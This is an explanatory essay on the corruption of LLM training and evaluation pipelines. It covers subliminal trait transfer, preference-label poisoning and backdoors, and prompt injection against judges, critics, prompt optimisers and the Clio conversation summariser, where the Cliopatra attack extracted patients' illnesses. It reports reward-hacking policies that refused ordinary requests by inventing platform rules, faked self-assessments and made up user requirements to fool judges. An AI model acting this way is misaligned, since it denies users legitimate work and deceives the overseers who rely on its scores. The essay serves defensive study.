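The paraphrases still passed on the teacher's trait when their content contradicted it. A dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, and its student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so mentioning dolphins doesn't explain the result. A check by a second model found softened insults in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may remain.

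### The shared base model

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and the student sharing a base model, meaning that both started from the same weights. It almost disappeared when the researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o. One explanation is that a trait and a pattern of numbers can be linked by accident inside a particular model. A copy of that model has the same link, so learning the pattern also strengthens the trait, whereas a different model has different links.

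Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, so their result doesn't show that paraphrases carry traits between different models. If the effect requires a shared base model, it would be considerably more limited. For example, it wouldn't occur with much of NVIDIA's synthetic data for Nemotron, which comes from Qwen models with a different base. It could still occur when a developer's model rewrites its own drafts, as in Constitutional AI.

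Two other results suggest that the condition isn't absolute. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on science exam questions, then trained students on number sequences the teachers wrote. One student, Qwen3-0.6B, learned from a larger model in the same family that doesn't share its weights. The student gained 6.3 points on the ARC-Challenge exam, while a student of an ordinary teacher lost 2.6. The gap on GPQA was only 1.5 points, or about three questions, and the researchers ran most of these tests once.

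Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to love a certain country, person or religion and to answer general questions briefly. They then removed every answer in which a word list or a model detected the preference. The preference still passed between model families. After training on answers from a Gemma teacher told to love Ronald Reagan, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan as its favourite in 74% of tests and Qwen3 14B in 96%, compared with 0% for students of a neutral teacher.

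Paraphrasing every answer with GPT-5.1-mini didn't reliably remove the preference. Neither did the ten other defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data, including a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted.

This effect may differ from the one seen with number sequences. Gisler and colleagues suspect that the answers still contained faint associations with the subject of the teacher's preference. One answer from the teacher that loved the United Kingdom listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. The paraphrase changed this to "trash bags", but paraphrasing doesn't change which items are on the list. Open-ended questions gave the strongest effect, which makes sense if the preference influences what the teacher chooses to write. The content would then contain many weak hints of the preference, and a model with a different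 base could learn from them.

### The generator as the source

Planted text comes from an outsider, and the generator may or may not pass it on, whereas subliminal learning starts with the generator itself. The sentences paraphrased by the model with a preference for dolphins were harmless, and a developer could have checked every one without finding anything wrong. Rewriting a page can therefore remove an outsider's trigger while adding a trace of the generator.

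An outsider would find this hard to exploit through planted text, because they would need to influence a large part of the dataset or the generator's own training. In these experiments, the teacher wrote every example under an instruction to love something, whereas one planted page would affect only the examples based on it. The proportion of poisoned examples also seems to matter more here than in most other poisoning experiments. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so clean data dilutes the effect.

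A generator may have picked up an unwanted trait in ordinary training, without any attacker involved, and inspecting its output may not reveal it. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator directly for such traits before using it to write data.

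## Text that addresses the judge or critic

A judge has to read the text it grades, so anyone who can write part of that text can address the judge. This happens, for example, when an exam question quotes the whole planted sentence about water filters. The developer can't simply delete such passages before grading, because the judge would no longer be grading what the generator wrote.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found serious weaknesses in judges, including vulnerability to prompt injections that make them select the response an attacker wants.

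### Three authors

Text that addresses a judge can come from an outsider, from another model whose answer the judge is comparing, or from the policy in training. These sources differ in what they can write and how often they can try.

An outsider who plants text in a document or prompt to influence a judge usually doesn't know which judge will read it, and never finds out whether the attempt worked. The document is usually part of the question, so both answers under comparison share it, and a demand for top marks would favour neither. The planted text can change the result only if it describes the kind of answer that should win, such as one that recommends a certain manufacturer, or if one of the answers quotes it.

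Developers often compare answers from several companies' models, so an attacker may control a model that writes one of them. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls such a model and has also poisoned the judge's training data. They trained a Llama 3 8B model to put a trigger in every answer, and trained a judge based on Mistral 7B to reward that trigger. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. In a weaker version, the attacker could only add the trigger to examples that already had top marks, as someone who publishes good answers on the web might. This still raised the score by 20%. The trigger is not an instruction, and training on clean data would not teach a judge to reward it.

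The policy writes a great many answers and receives a score for each one. One training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) involved 76,800 scored answers. The policy can therefore find out by trial and error what sways the judge, which an outsider would have to guess.

### Injection, bias and reward hacking

Judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with injection. They tend to favour long answers, flattering answers and answers that praise themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

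score = true quality + bias + random error

They define reward hacking as an increase in the bias term during training while true quality stays level or falls. To observe this, they used one judge to score answers normally and another to add a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the total. In six of eight settings, the total kept rising while the normal score levelled off or fell. When the bonus was for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 on a test of health advice, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

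Self-praise in an answer can involve injection, bias and reward hacking at once. It is injection if the judge follows the praise as an instruction to give a high mark, and bias if the judge gives the answer a higher score because it sounds confident. Reward hacking concerns how the policy came to write the praise. The text alone won't always show which of these is happening.

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed to have met the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. Scores fell when the researchers had a model regrade the answers and give credit only where it could quote supporting text. OpenAI reports that training versions of several leading models also reasoned directly about what the grader would reward, without special prompting.

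A judge's weaknesses matter only if the policy finds them. Lyu and colleagues took 14 kinds of empty answer that some judges mark as correct, such as a lone bracket or a phrase that introduces reasoning but leads to none. Before training, they calculated an "exposure" for each:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this kind × chance that the judge accepts one

In 12 of 36 training runs, the policy came to exploit at least one kind, and the first kind it exploited always had the highest exposure. That first kind was also the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6 of the 12 runs. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how often it was exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other was exploited in one.

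Hard problems were essential. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem and learned from how each score compared with the average of the eight. Under Lyu and colleagues' formula, an accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. An accepted empty answer therefore gets the most weight when the policy can rarely solve the problem honestly.

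The researchers had to plant the empty answers in the policy's earlier fine-tuning data, because the policy almost never wrote them otherwise. Without planting, it did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. In six further runs, it learned to do so when two kinds of empty answer made up 3% to 3.8% of that data. An outsider who contributed to a public fine-tuning dataset could, in principle, plant such answers, and the policy could then learn to exploit the judge.

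### From one verdict to the policy

When a judge labels comparisons for reinforcement learning, a wrong verdict reaches the policy in four steps:

1. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, follows the planted text and picks the worse answer.
2. The developer's software stores the prompt with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".
3. A reward model, which learns to predict such choices, trains on this example along with the others. It becomes slightly more likely to give answers like the chosen one a higher score.
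4. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training moves the policy towards whatever scores well.

Fixing the judge after it has labelled the data doesn't help, because the judge isn't used in the last step. The stored label also doesn't include a reason for the choice, so a reviewer may mistake a wrong label for a matter of taste.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to training a reward model, trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Other developers use the judge's scores as rewards during training, so a successful injection changes the reward immediately.

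*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. For example, the reward might come from a program that checks a numerical answer against a key. That protection disappears if a judge does the checking, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

### What 300 wrong labels can do

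Suppose that a judge labels 100,000 comparisons, that 0.5% of them contain an injection, and that 60% of those injections produce a wrong label:

100,000 × 0.005 × 0.6 = 300 wrong labels

That is 0.3% of the dataset. Research on poisoned human feedback gives some idea of whether this is enough.

In an early study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) took a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, added a trigger word to some of the prompts and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer counted as better. They wanted to produce a model that would comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

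The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced its accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger didn't change.

The policy was much harder to corrupt. In models of both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker targeted a single topic or if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice, though the backdoor was then weaker or narrower. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the method tolerates bad labels because human annotators often disagree. They also assumed that the developer would reuse the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning, which exposed the policy to the trigger.

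Later studies found lower thresholds. *SAFER* (2025) cites one in which poisoning 0.5% of the data created a backdoor under DPO, and another in which swapping 0.3% of labels was enough because the attacker chose the most effective ones. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which poisoning about 1% of the feedback doubled a model's toxicity when a trigger word was present. The table applies these rates to the example.

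| Result | Share of wrong labels | Wrong labels in 100,000 | Injections needed at 60% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour, with carefully chosen labels | 0.3% | 300 | 500 |
| Backdoor under DPO | 0.5% | 500 | about 830 |
| Doubled toxicity with a trigger | 1% | 1,000 | about 1,670 |
| Backdoor for one topic | 3% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Backdoor for any harmful request | 5% | 5,000 | about 8,330 |

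The 300 wrong labels equal the lowest threshold, but they would probably have less effect than the same number chosen by an attacker. Such an attacker needs to see the dataset and work out which changes would do the most damage, whereas an outsider who plants text in documents can't choose which comparisons the judge will label. If many unrelated people planted the injections, their wrong labels would also push the model in different directions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) draws this distinction between random errors and labels changed to steer a model towards a particular behaviour.

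A single attacker who always favoured one manufacturer would produce consistent labels, and teaching a model that narrow preference might take fewer labels than installing a backdoor. There may be no sharp threshold for the number needed. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that tests with a benchmark called PoisonBench showed a log-linear relationship between the amount of poisoned preference data and its effect on the model.

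The assumed 60% success rate is high for a good judge. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) hid requests for full marks in student essays and research papers, then had models grade them in about 40,000 trials. The requests raised scores by only 2.6 percentage points on average with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but by nearly 20 points with the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. Gemini 3 Pro was the most susceptible of the three newer models, and some injections in the longer papers raised its scores by more than 10 points.

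A shift of 2.6 points would reverse only close comparisons. If 5% of the injections in the example succeeded instead of 60%, they would produce 25 wrong labels. But Wanjura and colleagues tested simple requests that nobody had refined against the graders, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Developers also have a financial reason to use small judges, which are the most vulnerable.

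### What policies learn without an attacker

Researchers at Meta and Yale found that a policy can learn to write text resembling an injection with no outsider involved. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as correct. They used these scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

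The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score, while the reasoning judges also learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then practised predicting its scores. The researchers trained three policies, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, to earn high scores from these small judges. They used gpt-oss-120b only to grade the trained policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt didn't prevent it either, nor did penalising the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour.

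Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The policies earned high scores from their own judge and from gpt-oss-120b. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

The researchers then read 100 outputs from the best-known case, a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In these outputs, the policy consistently used the same strategy to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits. It cited a platform rule against the task, making up the rule's text to fit each request. It then added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended and wrote what looked like an independent assessment approving of the refusal.

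The strategy also worked on a judge not used in the experiment. In one default setting of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time in creative writing, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and slightly below OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly technical, it scored 39%.

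Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86% on the hard prompts, almost the same as o3. It made up extra requirements, said the user had set them, and met them in its own answer. GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, tended to accept these requirements as genuine, so the other model's answer was at a disadvantage for not meeting them.

The judge's prompt already contained guards against this. Liu and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in early tests, so they marked where each answer began and ended, and told the judge to treat everything in between as part of the answer. They also told it to check for text designed to win a high score and to rate any answer containing it as very poor. After finding the new strategy, they rewrote the prompt several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained with prompt injection in mind, still failed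 to detect it.

The small judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict whether policies trained with them would also score highly with gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, and a version trained to predict scores without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning scored 85.1. Policies trained with the first judge received high scores from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b, while those trained with the second received high scores only from their own judge. Copying the reasoning probably gave the first judge gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit one could exploit both.

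Developers might use a second judge to check whether a policy is really improving. In this experiment, that check would have caught the failures with non-reasoning judges but missed the more serious one, because the second judge accepted the same text. A person who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem immediately. The other two policies didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, and all the judges date from 2025, so it's unclear how often this would happen with current models.

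### False feedback in prompt optimisers

Automatic prompt optimisers use judges' scores to improve a prompt instead of a model's weights. The optimiser is a language model that reads a batch of user queries, the answers and their scores, then rewrites the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Developers could use such a tool to improve the prompt of a generator or judge, and a corrupted prompt would then affect everything that model wrote or graded.

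Zhao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this process to make a chatbot less safe. They ran the TextGrad optimiser for 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as both the optimiser and the chatbot, and told the optimiser to make the chatbot's answers more helpful. They recorded the highest rate at which the chatbot complied with harmful requests during those steps. The rate at the start was about 7%.

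| What the attacker did | Change in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Sent harmful queries | −2 points |
| Replaced the scores with ones that rewarded harm | +48 points |
| Wrote false scores inside harmful queries | +23 points |
| Did the same, but in a set with only 10% harmful queries | +10 points |
| Wrote false scores inside queries that the developer had marked off | +7 points |

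Harmful queries alone backfired, because the optimiser responded to them by telling the chatbot to refuse. False scores did far more damage. Replacing the real scores requires access to the scoring system, but anyone who can send a query can include a false score in it. The optimiser then apparently treated the user's text as the judge's feedback.

The developer's choice of score also mattered. The results in the table are for a helpfulness score that seems to also penalise harmful answers. When Zhao and colleagues scored only correctness, harmful queries alone raised compliance by 18 points, and false scores inside the queries raised it by 48. A newer model, GPT-5.1, started at about 1% compliance, but replacing its scores still raised this by 24 points. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be noise.

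Marking off the queries helped in this study, but marking off the answers didn't stop the policy in the Meta and Yale experiment. The attacker's text in this study was fixed, while the policy trained with the markers in place and had hundreds of steps to find text that worked despite them.

A corrupted prompt is also easier to find than corrupted weights, because a developer can read it. One of the optimised prompts told the chatbot to ignore its safety rules, which any reviewer would notice.

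### Critics

If a judge outputs only a number, text planted in its input can raise or lower the score, but none of that text reaches the next model. A critic's comments do go to the next model, so text planted in the critic's input can influence what that model is told to do.

In Constitutional AI, for example, if a draft about water filters quoted the planted sentence, the critic might follow it and criticize the answer for not recommending the manufacturer. It might instead repeat the claim that the filters remove all lead and request that the answer include it. The revision step would follow either critique, as designed, and the revised answer would then enter the training set.

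The judges' reasoning in the Meta and Yale study suggests that critics would repeat such claims. In one published example, gpt-oss-120b gave an answer 9 out of 9, writing that the policy forbade the essay, so the refusal was correct, and that the answer contained nothing adversarial. The rule it cited came from the answer it was grading. Another model given this reasoning as a critique would have read the false rule in the judge's words, without the markers that showed where the graded answer began and ended.

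A critique can also affect answers that the critic never saw. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt used in training a model to write short stories. The prompt gives a model a set of stories, with the reasoning and scores of a weak grader and an expert grader, and asks for a rubric that would help the weak grader agree with the expert. Text in one story that swayed either grader could therefore influence how the weak grader marks other stories.

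Critiques have an advantage over scores because a reviewer can read the reasons and may spot a strange one. But a critique that doesn't mention an injection is poor evidence that there wasn't one. In the grading experiment by Wanjura and colleagues, the three newer models mostly resisted the planted requests but mentioned them in only 1.4% of trials.

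## Red-teaming, generated evaluations and summaries of user conversations

Developers also use models to measure, for example, how often a new model misbehaves, whether a defence works, or what people use a chatbot for. These pipelines produce a score, a verdict or a description instead of a training example. A measurement is corrupted when text that a model read makes the result false. This differs from corrupted weights, where training on bad data changes how the model itself behaves.

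A developer who finds a corrupted measurement can remove the planted text and measure again. But the corruption can be difficult to find because it doesn't change the model under test, so the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal it.

### When a wrong score changes the weights

A wrong score affects a model's weights most directly when it is used as a reward, as it often is in reinforcement learning with a judge. Some red-teaming models are trained this way. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes training an attacker on the verdicts of a judge, which applies a rubric that another model wrote for each goal. The paper tests two judges, Qwen3-8B and the target model itself. If the target is the judge and doesn't recognise its own failures, training could steer the attacker away from attacks that work. The attacker's poor results would then make the target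 look safe.

Developers also use scores to choose which weights to keep. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model in 1,000 scenarios each. Version A misbehaves in 30 and version B in 50, but the judge misses half of B's failures because B's explanations are persuasive. The judge reports 30 failures for A and 25 for B, so the developer releases B, the worse model. This can happen without anyone tampering with either version's training.

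The topics users discuss can also influence training. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic staff on how the company made Claude refuse less often. The company looked at the topics of conversations, then hired people to write data on those topics and generated synthetic data on them too. An outsider who made a topic look popular could therefore affect what the company trains on without any of the outsider's text entering the training set, so searching that set for planted chats would find nothing.

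In one line of research, Anthropic had Claude autonomously train models to improve their scores on public benchmarks of common alignment failures. Any error in a benchmark then becomes part of the training target.

### Inside a red-teaming loop

An automated red-teaming loop needs an attacker, a target and a judge. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) sets out a version in which the target also helps to improve the attacks:

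1. The loop runs an attack against the target in a fresh copy of the task and records what the target does.
2. The judge reads the task and the record. If the attack succeeded, the loop stops and returns it.
3. If the attack failed, the target writes a criticism of it in the same session, where the evidence of what went wrong is still available.
4. The attacker reads the criticism, the failed attack and the history of earlier attempts, then writes a new attack.
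5. The loop repeats until an attack works or the attempts run out.

The same loop can test direct misuse or indirect prompt injection.

Each model's output becomes another's input. The judge reads what the target wrote, which may quote the attack. The attacker reads only the target's criticism, not its full session, but that criticism could repeat something from an outsider's web page if the target read one during the task.

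*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop that also trains the attacker. Each round includes several attacks per goal, and training compares the attacks that share a goal, so one inflated score also makes the others look worse. A judge model grades policy violations, while tests for excessive refusal use a simple check of whether the target refused, which text written to persuade a judge would not affect.

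In most loops of this kind, the developer's own models write nearly all the text, so outsiders have little chance to interfere. The target model is a more likely source of trouble. In the Meta and Yale study, a policy learned to write a fake assessment of its own answer, and several judges accepted it. That result comes from reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a model that picked up such a habit in training might carry it into its safety tests, especially if the same judge graded both.

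Red-teaming scores can also mislead when nobody is trying to deceive the judge. *ACEA* (2026), a system that sets attackers against defences, tested a deliberately minimal defence for 30 rounds. The defence blocked nothing, but its success rate was perfect because the target refused all 30 attacks unaided. ACEA also measures how much of that success was due to the defence, and that score was zero. A second run with another target gave the same result.

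Petri, the auditing system that Jose and Stastny used, has a similar structure. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, invent tools and their results, set the target's standing instructions and rewind the conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

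The current version of Petri comes with more than 170 scenario descriptions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. These descriptions are public, so they could end up in training data and help a model recognise the tests. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would corrupt the measurement even if nobody had planted any text. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more realistic scenarios to reduce this problem.

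### Tests made from prompts, documents and code

Developers want tests that resemble real use, so they can draw on user conversations. *Clio*, by hugobowne, summarises how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of which tasks the model prefers, Anthropic generated 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks from clusters of real conversations produced by Clio, its system for summarising conversations. Because the generator works from groups of similar chats, one unusual chat would have little effect on such a test, but a large number of planted chats could add a topic.

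Documents can supply test questions too. NVIDIA's pipelines write training questions from web pages, and a developer could use such questions as a test by keeping them out of training. A planted claim could then become part of the answer key. If the answer key included the claim about water filters and lead, a model that had learned the claim from the same page would score higher than one that correctly rejected it, and the test would fail to reveal the poisoning.

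A developer can test a model's coding ability by giving it a real repository and a bug report, as NVIDIA did to record training examples, and running the project's own checks on the result. A program that runs code is harder to manipulate than a judge. But outsiders wrote both the checks and the bug report, and a check that accepts faulty code would inflate every model's score. An instruction in the bug report might also distract some models more than others, so that the test partly measured resistance to injection instead of coding ability.

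The table separates weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated in red-teaming or testing systems from those that only follow from similar steps elsewhere.

| Weakness | Demonstrated in such a system? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The score credits a defence that did nothing | Yes, without planted text | *ACEA* |
| The tested model's text sways the judge | Yes, on the Arena-Hard benchmark; inferred for red-teaming loops | The Meta and Yale study |
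| The target's criticism carries planted text to the attacker | No | Generators that repeat claims from their sources |
| A planted claim becomes the correct answer in a test | No | The same |
| Planted chats change the topics that a test covers | No | The attack on a copy of Clio, described below |

### How Clio summarises conversations

The best-documented attack on a measurement pipeline concerns Clio, which Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having employees read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process, which has four main stages:

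1. **Extraction.** A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its prompt tells it to leave out personal information. Anthropic calls the answer a facet.
2. **Clustering.** Software groups facets with similar meanings and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of facets from each cluster, with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary.
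4. **Auditing.** Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

Clio also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy for browsing. Anthropic's shorter public description, *Clio* (2024), lists this as the fourth stage and treats the audit as a final check.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. They also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private data in the final clusters. They thought formal privacy guarantees would be hard to apply to free text, so they relied on several imperfect layers of protection.

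Clio helped Anthropic's safety staff find a network of automated accounts that was producing search-engine spam, and notice that a safety classifier was wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it did not use Clio's output to take action against accounts automatically.

In three of the four stages, a language model reads users' text or something derived from it. If an instruction in a chat remains after extraction, it becomes part of a facet, which the summarising model then reads.

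### Cliopatra

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested in *Cliopatra* (first released March 2026) whether planted chats could make Clio disclose what another user had told Claude. They attacked a copy of Clio that they rebuilt from its published prompts, not Anthropic's service. For each of 100 synthetic patients, they ran the copy on 1,000 public WildChat conversations, one conversation from the patient, and the attacker's own chats. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to find out which disease the patient had mentioned.

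Each planted chat described a patient with those known details, so that clustering would place it with the target's chat. It also contained an instruction telling the summarising model to include the medical history. That instruction was inside another one, which stopped the extracting model from rephrasing any of this. The attacker planted 49 copies, one fewer than the minimum cluster size, so the cluster could appear in the results only if another chat joined it.

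The researchers tested the attack with four families of models running the rebuilt system. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed each disease from the known details alone and was right 22% of the time.

| Models running the system | Planted chats joined the target's cluster | Correct disease, using a text search | Correct disease, using a model to read the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% |
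| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 42% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% |

The success rates include lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever the summaries gave no answer. In a stricter version of the text search, the attacker named a disease only if a matching summary mentioned it. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease for 17 of the 100 patients and was right about all 17. Guessing would be right for about 18 of the other 83, for a total of 35, close to the 34% in the table. So the summaries disclosed the illness of about one patient in six, and the attacker could tell which answers to trust. With Qwen models, the strict version gave an answer for 65 patients and was right 98% of the time.

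The attack depended on failures in the first stage, because a planted instruction could not recover a disease that the extracting model had already removed. Even without an attacker, 49% of the facets that Claude extracted still contained the disease and 53% contained the patient's gender.

The researchers also used the attack to look for API keys, the secret codes that give software access to an online service, and recovered them from 56 of 100 coding chats. But those chats asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to survive extraction.

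### What the auditor missed

Annamalai and colleagues tested the auditing stage separately, in follow-up runs where the attacker knew five symptoms. The auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. The first version of the paper reported the same result for 205 summaries. More than half received the top privacy rating, and using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor made no difference.

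The reasons given in the auditor's output for its ratings were that the summaries contained no names or places and that the symptoms were common. Its prompt focuses on such details. An age, a gender and a few symptoms identify a patient only to someone who already knows them, and the auditor had no information about what an attacker might know.

The summaries may have broken Clio's own rules. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the company's current view of privacy harms. These include learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious medical condition, "even where the data never states it directly". By that definition, the auditor missed every leak.

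### From 1,000 chats to a real service

The attack became much weaker as the number of conversations grew, because the planted chats were less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the strict version gave an answer for 26% of patients when there were 1,000 chats, 8% when there were 10,000 and 2% when there were 100,000. An attacker who guessed in all the other cases would do little better than one who never saw the summaries. The few answers that came from summaries were still always right.

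Planting more chats doesn't solve this. With 1,000 copies among 100,000 conversations, 9% of targets joined the planted cluster in the Claude runs. But the summarising model reads only about 50 facets from a cluster, so it would read the target's about 5% of the time. The chance that a target joins the cluster and has its facet read is therefore about 0.45%.

An attacker would face another obstacle in a real service, because Clio analyses only a sample of conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research teams use it, each on about 250,000 conversations. If such a sample contained one in every 1,000 conversations, an attacker would have to plant 49,000 chats to get an average of 49 into it, and the target's chat would still have only a 0.1% chance of being included. The real system also requires a minimum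 number of accounts per cluster, whereas the algorithm published for the rebuilt system checks only the number of chats.

Anthropic gives similar reasons for calling the attack impractical. It publishes a study's time window only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. Its staff read every cluster before sharing it. It also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack the published clusters for two weeks, and they could not identify any user.

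Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover someone who plants chats. The outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Human reviewers might not notice anything wrong with the resulting summary either. In a stealthier version of the attack, the summary looked like an ordinary request about the disease. With Claude models, only 15% of these summaries mentioned the patient's age, gender or symptoms, down from 100%, and the attack worked almost as often.

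Soon after the paper came out, Ted, an independent privacy consultant, wrote a blog post about it called *Research highlight*. Ted thought Anthropic should have justified its privacy claims more rigorously, but suggested that Clio might not need a stronger guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has released the clusters from all three outside studies.

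Distorting a study is also easier than disclosing one person's illness. In its threat model, Anthropic mentions an adversary who plants conversations to make a topic look bigger or create a cluster. Anthropic treats this as a research integrity problem and considers it impractical for the same reasons. But this attacker doesn't need any particular person's chat to be in the sample. If one conversation in 1,000 is sampled and a cluster needs 50, about 50,000 planted chats would be enough on average to create one, provided that they were grouped together and came from enough accounts. That would be a large operation, but one person with a script and many accounts might manage it.

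A distorted study would be hard to detect because, to protect users' privacy, nobody reads the underlying conversations. Staff would not see, for example, that a thousand chats were nearly identical. Anthropic has already had this problem with honest mistakes. Badly worded questions produced misleading categories in the outside studies, and the company withheld the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected such an error. It also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a change in a topic's size may not reflect a real change in the conversations.

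### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the judgement of an auditing model with a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output. Let *M* be a process that includes some randomness, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that are the same except that one contains an extra record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *E*:

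Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the output can reveal about whether any one record was in the data. When δ is zero, adding a record can make an outcome at most 4% more likely if ε is 0.04, and at most 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built on this principle at Google. *SHIP* (2026), a paper on the same problem, describes the system as a differentially private version of Clio. URANIA adds random noise when it finds the centres of clusters and again when it estimates their sizes. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each summary from the most common keywords alone.

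This design removes the route that Cliopatra used. A planted instruction can influence the model that reads it, but that model can only choose five keywords for the chat. The summarising model never receives users' sentences or paraphrases of them.

The protection that differential privacy gives against prompt injection depends on ε, so *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) goes too far in saying that the guarantee makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data because of prompt injection. Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on URANIA at two very weak privacy levels and made the test as hard as they could by using the list of diseases as the keyword list. The table shows how often the strict version of the attack was right when it named a disease.

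| System | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
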